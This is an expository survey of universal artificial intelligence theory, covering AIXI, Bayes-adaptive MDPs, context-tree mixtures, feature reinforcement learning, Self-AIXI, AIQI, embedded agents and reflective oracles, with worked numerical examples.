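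Hutter considers a universal agent with 2^65536 possible action–percept pairs and a lifetime of up to 2^32 cycles. It can meet at most one in 2^65504 of these pairs. Even a single camera image would hardly ever recur, let alone a history. Hutter doesn't expect useful actions in roughly the first 2^16 cycles.

AIXI can still learn if, as Hutter assumes, the world's rules are simple compared with the data. At 2^16 bits per cycle, a record of 2^24 cycles contains about 2^40 bits, much of it incompressible noise, but the program behind it may be far shorter. Each percept is evidence about programs, and a program also makes predictions for histories that have never occurred, so AIXI can learn without repeated visits to the same state.

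### An unknown MDP becomes a larger known one

AIξ can also use a class that contains only MDPs. Suppose a robot starts in a lobby. The stairs always lead to the office, where the robot receives a reward of 0.5. The lift takes it to the shop (reward 1), the office (0.5) or the cellar (0), with fixed but unknown probabilities. After each trip, the robot spends one cycle returning to the lobby without reward. Its lifetime is three cycles, so it chooses between the stairs and the lift in cycles 1 and 3.

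The agent needs a prior over the lift's three probabilities, and it can use a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from the bandit example to more than two outcomes. The distribution has one count per outcome, and the predicted probability of an outcome is its count divided by the sum of the counts. With counts of 1, 1 and 1, each destination has probability 1/3. If the lift goes to the shop, the counts become 2, 1 and 1, and the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

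| First lift ride | Counts afterwards (shop, office, cellar) | Expected reward of a second ride | Better choice in cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shop | 2, 1, 1 | 0.625 | lift |
| office | 1, 2, 1 | 0.5 | tie |
| cellar | 1, 1, 2 | 0.375 | stairs |

The stairs and the lift both have an expected reward of 0.5 in cycle 1. Starting with the stairs is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in total. Starting with the lift is worth 0.5 + (0.625 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 1.04, so the robot takes the lift.

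In general, the agent keeps a count α(s, a, s′) for every state, action and next state. The pair (s, α) is the state of a larger MDP, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. If rewards depend only on the state reached, its Bellman equation is

V(s, α) = max over a of Σ over s′ of [α(s, a, s′) / α(s, a)] · [r(s′) + γ · V(s′, α′)],

where α(s, a) is the sum of the counts for s and a, and α′ is α with 1 added to α(s, a, s′). Everything in this equation is known, so learning the small MDP has become planning in the large one.

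The robot's choice in the lobby in cycle 3 depends on what happened in cycle 1 because the robot doesn't know the lift's probabilities. If it knew them, its best action would depend only on the room and the number of cycles left, as in each candidate MDP. The mixture of these MDPs isn't an MDP over rooms, because its predictions use posterior weights, which depend on earlier rides. Including the counts from those rides in the state, along with the room, restores the Markov property.

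The counts are much shorter than the history, because the order of the rides doesn't matter. After 100 lift rides there are 5,151 possible sets of counts, compared with about 5 · 10^47 sequences of destinations. But the larger MDP never returns to an earlier state either, since the counts only grow. Planning is also harder than in a bandit, because an action affects the robot's next room and therefore which counts it can update. Hutter describes Bayesian learners of this kind as implementations of AIξ whose enormous computational demands still limit them severely. He considers the optimal balance of exploration and exploitation intractable in all but extremely simple cases, such as bandits.

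### Mixtures over context trees

Veness and colleagues use a class of models that lies between MDPs and all computable environments. They encode actions and percepts as bits, and each model predicts the percept bits one at a time from a recent stretch of the history, whose length can vary.

A prediction suffix tree determines how many recent bits are used to predict the next one. The predictor reads the record backwards, following one branch per bit, until it reaches a leaf, which contains the probability that the next bit is 1. In one example, the leaves are "1", "01" and "00", with the most recent bit written first. The record 1110 leads to the leaf "01", where the probability is 0.3.

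Each leaf estimates probabilities from counts. After a zeros and b ones, its estimate for another 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), which starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.75 after a single 1. Counting works here because short contexts recur, unlike complete histories. The algorithm adds the bits of each action to the history without updating any counts, so actions are treated as inputs, as they are in AIXI's environments.

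The weight of each tree is 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of a description of its shape. The description has a 1 for every branching point and a 0 for every leaf except those at the maximum depth D. For D = 3, the tree above has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. The weights of all trees up to depth D add up to 1. Smaller trees get more weight, just as shorter programs do in AIXI, but here the lengths are computable.

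There are 458,330 trees of depth at most 5, and the number roughly squares with each further level. The mixture is still cheap to compute because the trees share their parts. At each node above the maximum depth, the algorithm uses

P(node) = ½ · P(if the tree stops here) + ½ · P(branch 0) · P(branch 1),

and the value at the root is the weighted sum over all trees. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so the time per bit grows in proportion to D instead of the number of trees. The full agent has a separate tree mixture for each bit of the percept, and plans by sampling possible futures.

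Veness and colleagues show that the mixture learns to predict any stationary k-th order Markov environment if the trees are deep enough. None of the models in the class is exactly stationary, because each keeps updating its probabilities, but they are close enough for the convergence proof. The class leaves out environments that depend on older history, such as the lamp environment. If a cycle takes four bits, a tree of depth 40 covers only the last ten cycles, so after a longer wait the lamp's colour is no longer in the history it uses to predict. AIXI's mixture has no maximum depth, but it is incomputable.

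### Choosing states by the length of a code

Hutter wrote in 2007 that no obvious measure of similarity between histories applies in every environment, so the agent couldn't effectively reduce the number of histories. In 2009 he introduced feature reinforcement learning, which lets the agent search for a reduction that suits its own experience. A map Φ turns each history into a state, s_t = Φ(history). The map may ignore most of a camera image, and what it should ignore depends on the task. Hutter points out that small details of an image don't matter for driving a car but can matter a great deal for buying a painting.

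He rates each map by

Cost(Φ) = bits for the states, given the actions + bits for the rewards, given the states and actions + bits for Φ itself.

Coding n independent symbols from a set of m takes about n · H + ½ · (m − 1) · log₂ n bits, where H is the entropy of the observed frequencies and the second term is the number of bits needed to describe those frequencies. In an MDP, the states that follow a given state and action are independent draws, so the formula applies separately to each state-action pair. Having very few states makes the rewards hard to predict, but describing the states themselves takes many bits if there are very many of them.

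In Hutter's test example, each observation is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation, plus the current one. The agent has only one action. The next table shows the results of applying his formulas to 1,000 cycles.

| Observations kept | States | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
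| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

Two observations determine the reward, and the map that keeps exactly two eventually has the shortest code length, although after 20 cycles the map that keeps none is still slightly shorter, at 46 bits compared with 48. The search for a map randomly splits and merges states and usually keeps changes that shorten the code.

The criterion can fail when the reward depends on the agent's choice. The lamp environment is an example, although Hutter doesn't discuss it. Suppose the agent presses buttons at random, and one map records only whether the door is open while another also records the last colour. Recording the colour makes the reward predictable, which saves one bit per trip. But each new colour is a coin toss, so describing it as part of the state takes one bit, which cancels the saving. The larger map also has more frequencies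 to describe, so the criterion selects the map without the colour, which halves the best reward the agent can earn.

Hutter suspects that the cost penalizes large state spaces too strongly, and proposes a revised version that codes only the rewards and averages over the states. Under this version, both maps in the lamp environment predict the rewards equally well, and the smaller one again has the lower cost. He lists the choice of criterion as an open problem.

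### Merging histories with similar values

The 2014 paper replaces prediction with value. Write Q*(h, a) for the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. Hutter's main condition is that if a map sends two histories h and h̃ to the same state, then

|Q*(h, a) − Q*(h̃, a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

The states need not form an MDP. One builds a substitute MDP by averaging, with any weights, the transition probabilities over all histories that share a state, and then solves it as usual.

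For the lamp, the condition allows three states: "waiting", "door after red" and "door after green". Waiting after red has the same value as waiting after green, so merging them gives ε = 0. The merged process isn't Markov, because the next door state depends on a colour that "waiting" doesn't record, but the substitute MDP still gives the correct values and presses. The map has to read the colour from the history when the door opens, so some part of the agent must remember it. A map that merges the two door states violates the condition, because pressing left is worth 1 more than pressing right in one and 1 less in the other.

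If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most

V*(h) − V(h) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

To see why, let δ be the largest gap between Q* and the value of the same action in the substitute MDP. Merging histories contributes at most ε to this gap, and errors in later values contribute at most γδ. So δ ≤ ε + γδ, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ). An agent that chooses actions by the substitute values loses at most 2δ on each choice, and at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in total if it chooses this way forever.

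Rounding the Q*-values to a grid of width ε yields a suitable map for any environment. For a permitted loss of ε′, Hutter bounds the number of states by

(3 / (ε′ · (1 − γ)³))^|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. With γ = 0.9, values range up to 10. If the agent may lose 1 and has two actions, nine million states are enough, whether its observations are coin tosses or video images, and however far back the relevant events lie.

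The exponent is a serious weakness, since ten actions raise the bound to about 6 · 10^34 states. Majeed and Hutter later reduced it by splitting each action into a series of two-way choices. With 1,024 actions, the agent makes ten such choices per cycle, and the exponent falls from 1,024 to 2. The discount per choice becomes γ^(1/10), which increases the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ by at most 10³. By a rough calculation with γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, the bound drops from about 10^3560 states to 9 · 10^12, and the loss grows by at most 10 percent.

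Hutter also asks whether it would be enough to merge histories with the same best action and nearly the same optimal value. The number of states would then grow only in proportion to the number of actions. He proves that this works if the values are exactly equal and leaves the approximate case open. Sharing a best action alone isn't enough. In his counterexample, action α earns 1/6 in one state and 1 in the other, and action β earns 0 and 1/2, so a short-sighted agent should always choose α. But α always leads to the poorer state, while β leads to each state half the time. When the states are merged and the rewards averaged, α appears to earn 1/6 and β 1/4, so β is optimal in the substitute MDP.

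The map requires Q*, and an agent that had Q* could act on it without the map. Hutter raises this objection himself and answers that a learner can search a class of maps that contains a good one, and that the states it finds need not be Markov. Once the learner has a map, the map's states recur, and visit frequencies converge to a substitute MDP under fairly weak conditions. Hutter suggests that this may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs, such as Q-learning, often work outside them, and Majeed and Hutter later proved that Q-learning converges for some non-Markov environments. But the 2014 paper only sketches how to find the map, which is the hardest part of learning from histories.

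### What generality costs

For finite MDPs, some algorithms take a number of clearly suboptimal actions that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions and with 1/(1 − γ). The agent in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* uses one of these algorithms. It adds an imaginary state with a very high reward, which seems easiest to reach through actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent tries them. Such bounds show how much experience is enough, but they compare each action with the best one still available, so falling into a trap can count as a single mistake.

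No comparable bound holds for all computable environments, as HeavenHell and the search for one rewarding action among N showed earlier.

This is a good reason to use states when a designer can name them, as in chess. But the value of the guarantee depends on the choice of states. In the lamp environment, an MDP learner with one observation of memory can satisfy its guarantee and still earn only half the possible reward, because the guarantee compares it only with other policies that forget the colour. A defender of complete histories can also point out that AIξ's class may contain all the MDPs a designer would consider. If one of them is true and has a reasonable prior weight, its predictions soon dominate along the agent's path. However, AIξ has no guarantee that it will explore enough, and it needs much more computing time.

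The 2014 theorem somewhat weakens the case for complete histories, since a finite set of states is nearly sufficient in every environment once the discount and the permitted loss are fixed. But it gives no way to compute those states with finite memory. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) gives a reason to expect that memory will remain a problem. It models the agent as a program running inside a larger computation and shows that such an agent in effect faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. Because its world is always larger than it is, the agent has to keep adapting its summary of the past.

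Recent work on universal agents, including *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), has mostly continued to use complete histories.

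## Agents that predict their own actions or returns

AIXI's definition treats the agent's actions as inputs from outside the modelled world. Hutter models the agent and the environment as separate machines, so no program in the mixture has to model how the agent chooses its actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game simulates the player. A robot is less separate from its world because the same physical laws govern its processor and its wheels.

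AIXI's hypotheses also exclude AIXI itself, because the mixture contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's choices are harder to compute than that. If two AIXI agents play a repeated game, each one's environment includes the other, so the earlier bound on prediction errors no longer applies. Adding AIXI to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the larger class has a new mixture, whose Bayes-optimal agent may also lie outside the class.

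### Conditioning on an action

In a 2007 article, Hutter raises the alternative of treating actions as random variables. The universal distribution then covers the whole sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …, and the agent conditions on an action instead of supplying it as an input.

Suppose an agent faces a machine with a left and a right button. The agent has two hypotheses, which cover its own behaviour as well as the machine's.

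| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Chance that the agent presses left | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| generous machine | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| stingy machine | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the agent treats its actions as inputs, the weights stay at 1/2. Left then has an expected reward of 0.4 and right 0.6, and right gives 0.2 more reward on either machine. If the agent instead conditions on pressing left, the press is evidence for the generous machine, whose weight rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Conditioning on pressing right lowers that weight to 0.1. The expected reward is now 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72 for left and 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28 for right, so the agent presses left.

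In general, conditioning gives hypothesis ν a weight proportional to w_ν · ν(h_<t a_t), where the second factor includes the probabilities of the actions, but for AIXI these probabilities cancel.

Philosophers call the first calculation causal decision theory and the second evidential decision theory. A causal theorist objects that pressing left can't turn a low-reward machine into a high-reward one. An evidential theorist answers that if pressing left really is correlated with having a high-reward machine, agents who press left get more reward on average. If the correlation exists only in the agent's prior, pressing left reduces its reward by 0.2.

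The two calculations agree when the agent's policy and the environment are independent, as they would be if the chance of pressing left were 0.5 under both hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider a mixture over all pairs of a policy π and an environment ν with weights 2^(−K(π)) · 2^(−K(ν)). Conditioning on actions in this mixture gives AIXI's usual percept predictions, up to the choice between equivalent universal mixtures.

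### Where joint prediction fails

Dropping the independence assumption gives an agent that Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. It predicts percepts by conditioning the universal distribution on the history, including its own actions, and plans by expectimax. But that distribution doesn't generate its actions, so the usual convergence results don't cover them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

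Wyeth and Hutter use an environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI's mixture contains this environment, so the probability it assigns to the correct percepts never falls below some positive constant, whatever the actions. They show that for the joint mixture, some action sequence drives this probability to zero. Along that sequence, the probability the joint mixture assigns to the next percept keeps dropping clearly below 1, although every percept just repeats the last action. The joint mixture therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's, and they conjecture that AIXI's doesn't dominate the joint mixture either.

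Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 fixes this case. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled distribution learns every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, for any action sequence. In the copying environment, the wrong percept's probability must therefore go to zero even without rescaling, and the remaining shortfall in the correct percept's probability is semimeasure loss. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for stochastic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

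These negative results don't show that joint AIXI would act badly, because the harmful action sequences are uncomputable and joint AIXI may never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter also mention another mixture, which updates each hypothesis's weight only on how well it predicted the percepts given the actions. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint one.

### Self-AIXI

Three later agents predict their own behaviour or its results. The table compares them with AIXI, which mixes over environments, predicts percepts and searches the full expectimax tree.

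| Agent | Mixture over | What it predicts | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI | environments and, separately, policies | percepts and its own actions | best action now, assuming its predicted behaviour afterwards |
| AIQI | return-predictors | its own future reward, rounded | action with the highest predicted return |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | universes that include the agent | percepts and actions jointly | planning with these predictions, or a policy trained from them |

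Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It keeps a mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that each policy gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the agent's actions. The agent then chooses

a_t = argmax over a of Q^ζ_ξ(h_<t, a),

where Q^ζ_ξ is the expected return in ξ of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. The formula has one maximum, over the current action. Later actions are averaged over, like percepts.

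This works only if the agent's beliefs about itself are good enough. In a game with two presses per round, suppose left followed by left gives reward 1, left followed by right gives 0, and starting with right gives 0.3 regardless of the second press. An expectimax agent that knows these rules presses left twice. Suppose Self-AIXI also knows them but has two candidate policies for itself. Policy A presses left after a first left with probability 0.95, and policy B does so with probability 0.05. If A has weight 0.2 and B has weight 0.8, the predicted chance of a second left is 0.2 · 0.95 + 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.23. Starting with left therefore has an expected reward of 0.23, which is less than 0.3, so the agent starts with right. After a first left it would have pressed left again, because that press gives reward 1 immediately, but it never learns this about itself because it never starts with left.

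Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI becomes optimal, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* criticizes the proof's assumptions as ad hoc, in particular one called off-policy sensibility. The paper replaces them with random exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability τ in each cycle. With τ = 0.1, the agent in the example sometimes presses left first by chance and then nearly always presses left again. One such round raises A's weight to 0.83 and the predicted chance of a second left to 0.79, so the agent changes its first press.

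The repaired theorem mainly requires that the true environment be in the class behind ξ and that the agent's own policy, including its random exploration, be in the class behind ζ. With probability 1, the agent's value then eventually stays within a margin ε of the best value still attainable. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the paper's inequalities give an ε of about 2τ/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.1 requires τ to be at most 0.0005.

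The second condition is an example of what the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth in 1993, which requires the agent's beliefs to give positive weight to what is actually happening. It is hard to satisfy here because the agent's policy depends on ζ, and ζ has to contain that policy.

### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment, but AIQI (short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction") does not. AIQI predicts how much reward it will get after each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it explores at random, which it does at rate τ.

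The quantity it predicts is the return over the next H cycles,

R = (1 − γ) · (r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(H−1) r_(t+H−1)),

rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. With γ = 0.5, H = 2 and M = 10, rewards of 1 and 1 give R = 0.75, which rounds to 0.7. A return-predictor assigns a probability to each rounded value, given the history and the next action. AIQI mixes over many such predictors and updates their weights as returns come in.

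However, the agent has to wait for each return. With H = 3, the return for cycle 9 includes the rewards of cycles 10 and 11, so the agent can't use it to predict in cycle 10. AIQI therefore runs N separate mixtures in rotation, with N at least H. Each mixture handles every N-th cycle, and by its next turn the agent knows the returns for all of that mixture's earlier cycles.

AIQI's main theorem concerns the same margin ε. It assumes a grain of truth, which here means that each of the N classes contains the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. The parameters must also satisfy

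- τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10 and M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ)),
- an H large enough that γ^H ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10,
- N ≥ H + log_γ(ε/5).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this means exploring in at most one cycle in 10,000, rounding returns to steps of 0.0001 or finer, looking 917 cycles ahead and running at least 1,307 mixtures. With these settings, AIQI's loss compared with the best policy from the same history eventually stays at or below 0.1, with probability 1, in every environment of the class. The paper cites Lattimore and Hutter's result that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for loss bounds below 1/4.

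The proof starts from dominance. Each mixture contains the true return distribution, so the mixture's predictions converge to that distribution along the agent's history. Random exploration gives every action some probability, so the predictions also converge for short action sequences that the agent would rarely choose. AIQI's action is then nearly the best available, assuming it follows its current policy afterwards. Let δ_1 be the most the agent could gain by changing only its next action, and δ_∞ its total shortfall from the optimum. The paper shows that δ_∞ is at most δ_1 plus γ times the expected shortfall one cycle later. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that δ_∞ is at most about δ_1/(1 − γ).

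As with Thompson sampling, this guarantee doesn't rule out falling into a trap. With two actions and τ = 0.0001, AIQI takes an action it believes to be harmful about once in 20,000 cycles. If that action leads to an inescapable trap, the agent will eventually fall into it.

The paper also proves that AIQI lacks the self-optimizing property that Hutter proved for Bayes-optimal agents. When another policy chooses the actions, AIQI learns that policy's returns. One case of the proof uses the two-press game. Suppose that after a first left, the other policy presses left again only 15 percent of the time. AIQI learns that starting with left is worth 0.15 and starting with right is worth 0.3. When it takes over, it starts with right, although pressing left twice would earn 1. An agent with a model of the game could work out that pressing left twice is better without ever seeing the better policy.

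The paper's experiments compare a computable version of AIQI with the older context-tree agent of Veness and colleagues. AIQI's context trees predict returns instead of percepts. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a simplified poker, and a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent has to reach a goal. Each experiment used eight random seeds.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker | Grid |
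|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles looked ahead, both agents | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Simulations per decision, older agent | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Return levels M, AIQI | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Total cycles, AIQI | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total cycles, older agent | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Given the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward than the older agent in all three tasks because it doesn't run simulations. The older agent can reach optimal play, but needs orders of magnitude more computation. These results are evidence that predicting returns takes little computation, but they don't test the theorem, because the runs used N = H without the extra mixtures the proof needs, and M = 9 is too coarse to give a useful margin.

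### Agents inside their universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* returns to joint prediction. Its agents mix over universes, each of which describes both the agent and everything around it, including any other agents. An agent's own choices can therefore be evidence about other agents.

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each player gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. The agent gives weight p to universes in which the other player is its copy and makes the same move. In the remaining universes, the other player's move is an independent coin toss. If the agent treats its action as an input that leaves the other's move unchanged, its expected reward is 0.3 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting. If it conditions on its action,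 its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.3p for cooperating and 0.6 − 0.4p for defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 3/7.

The paper argues that a prior based on program length favours such links. A description of a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit policy needs to include that policy only once, while two unrelated policies of this length take about 2,000 bits. The paper proves that under this prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information, though the amount can be small. A copy is far more probable than any other particular opponent, but there are so many other possible opponents that together they may be more probable than a copy. In the example, each round in which both players make the same move doubles the odds in favour of a copy, so if p starts at 0.01, it passes 3/7 after seven such rounds.

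The main theorem is that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play converges to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. The subjectivity is an important limitation, because an agent that always defects gets no direct evidence about how its opponent would respond to cooperation, just as AIXI learned nothing about the lever it never pressed. The paper also defines a stronger equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

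### Classes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI, AIQI and the embedded agents all need a class that contains the agent itself. Finding a large class that meets this condition is hard, but a class with a single policy can meet it trivially. In any game, for example, each player can consider only the strategies that the others play in one fixed Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The players' beliefs are then correct, but they don't learn anything.

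Self-reference is an obstacle to an agent predicting its own behavior. If a machine could correctly predict its own output, it could then print the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this contradiction by answering some queries at random. A machine can query such an oracle about whether a given machine, possibly itself, prints 1 with probability above p. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may randomize. Suppose a machine queries whether it will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

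Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles in 2016 to build a class of policies that can include optimal responses to one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends and corrects this construction. The 2016 paper focused on unknown games and, according to the 2025 paper, did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known game.

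The new class contains every computable strategy, as well as a Bayes-optimal strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two versions of the grain of truth. In the weaker version, the agent's beliefs must assign positive probability to every event that has positive probability in its true environment, and its Bayes-optimal strategy must belong to the class. The stronger version also requires the true environment to be a component of the mixture with positive weight.

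If Bayesian players know the game and repeat it forever, the weaker version is enough for them to converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. The players converge to approximately this play even though Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to randomize.

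If the game is unknown, Bayes-optimal players may explore too little to learn it. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use players that follow Thompson sampling, and need a strong grain of truth for the sampling strategies themselves. These players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves the same for several AIQI agents, provided each has a grain of truth about the environment the others create. The oracle can supply suitable classes if AIQI is allowed to break ties at random.

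Wyeth and colleagues also construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, answering a question that Catt and colleagues left open.

The oracle is limit computable, and so are these agents' strategies. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better computability result than any shown for AIXI without a margin of error, and they consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They name one serious limitation. The agent can predict a world that contains agents like itself, but it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the theory would apply to an agent that improves its own program.
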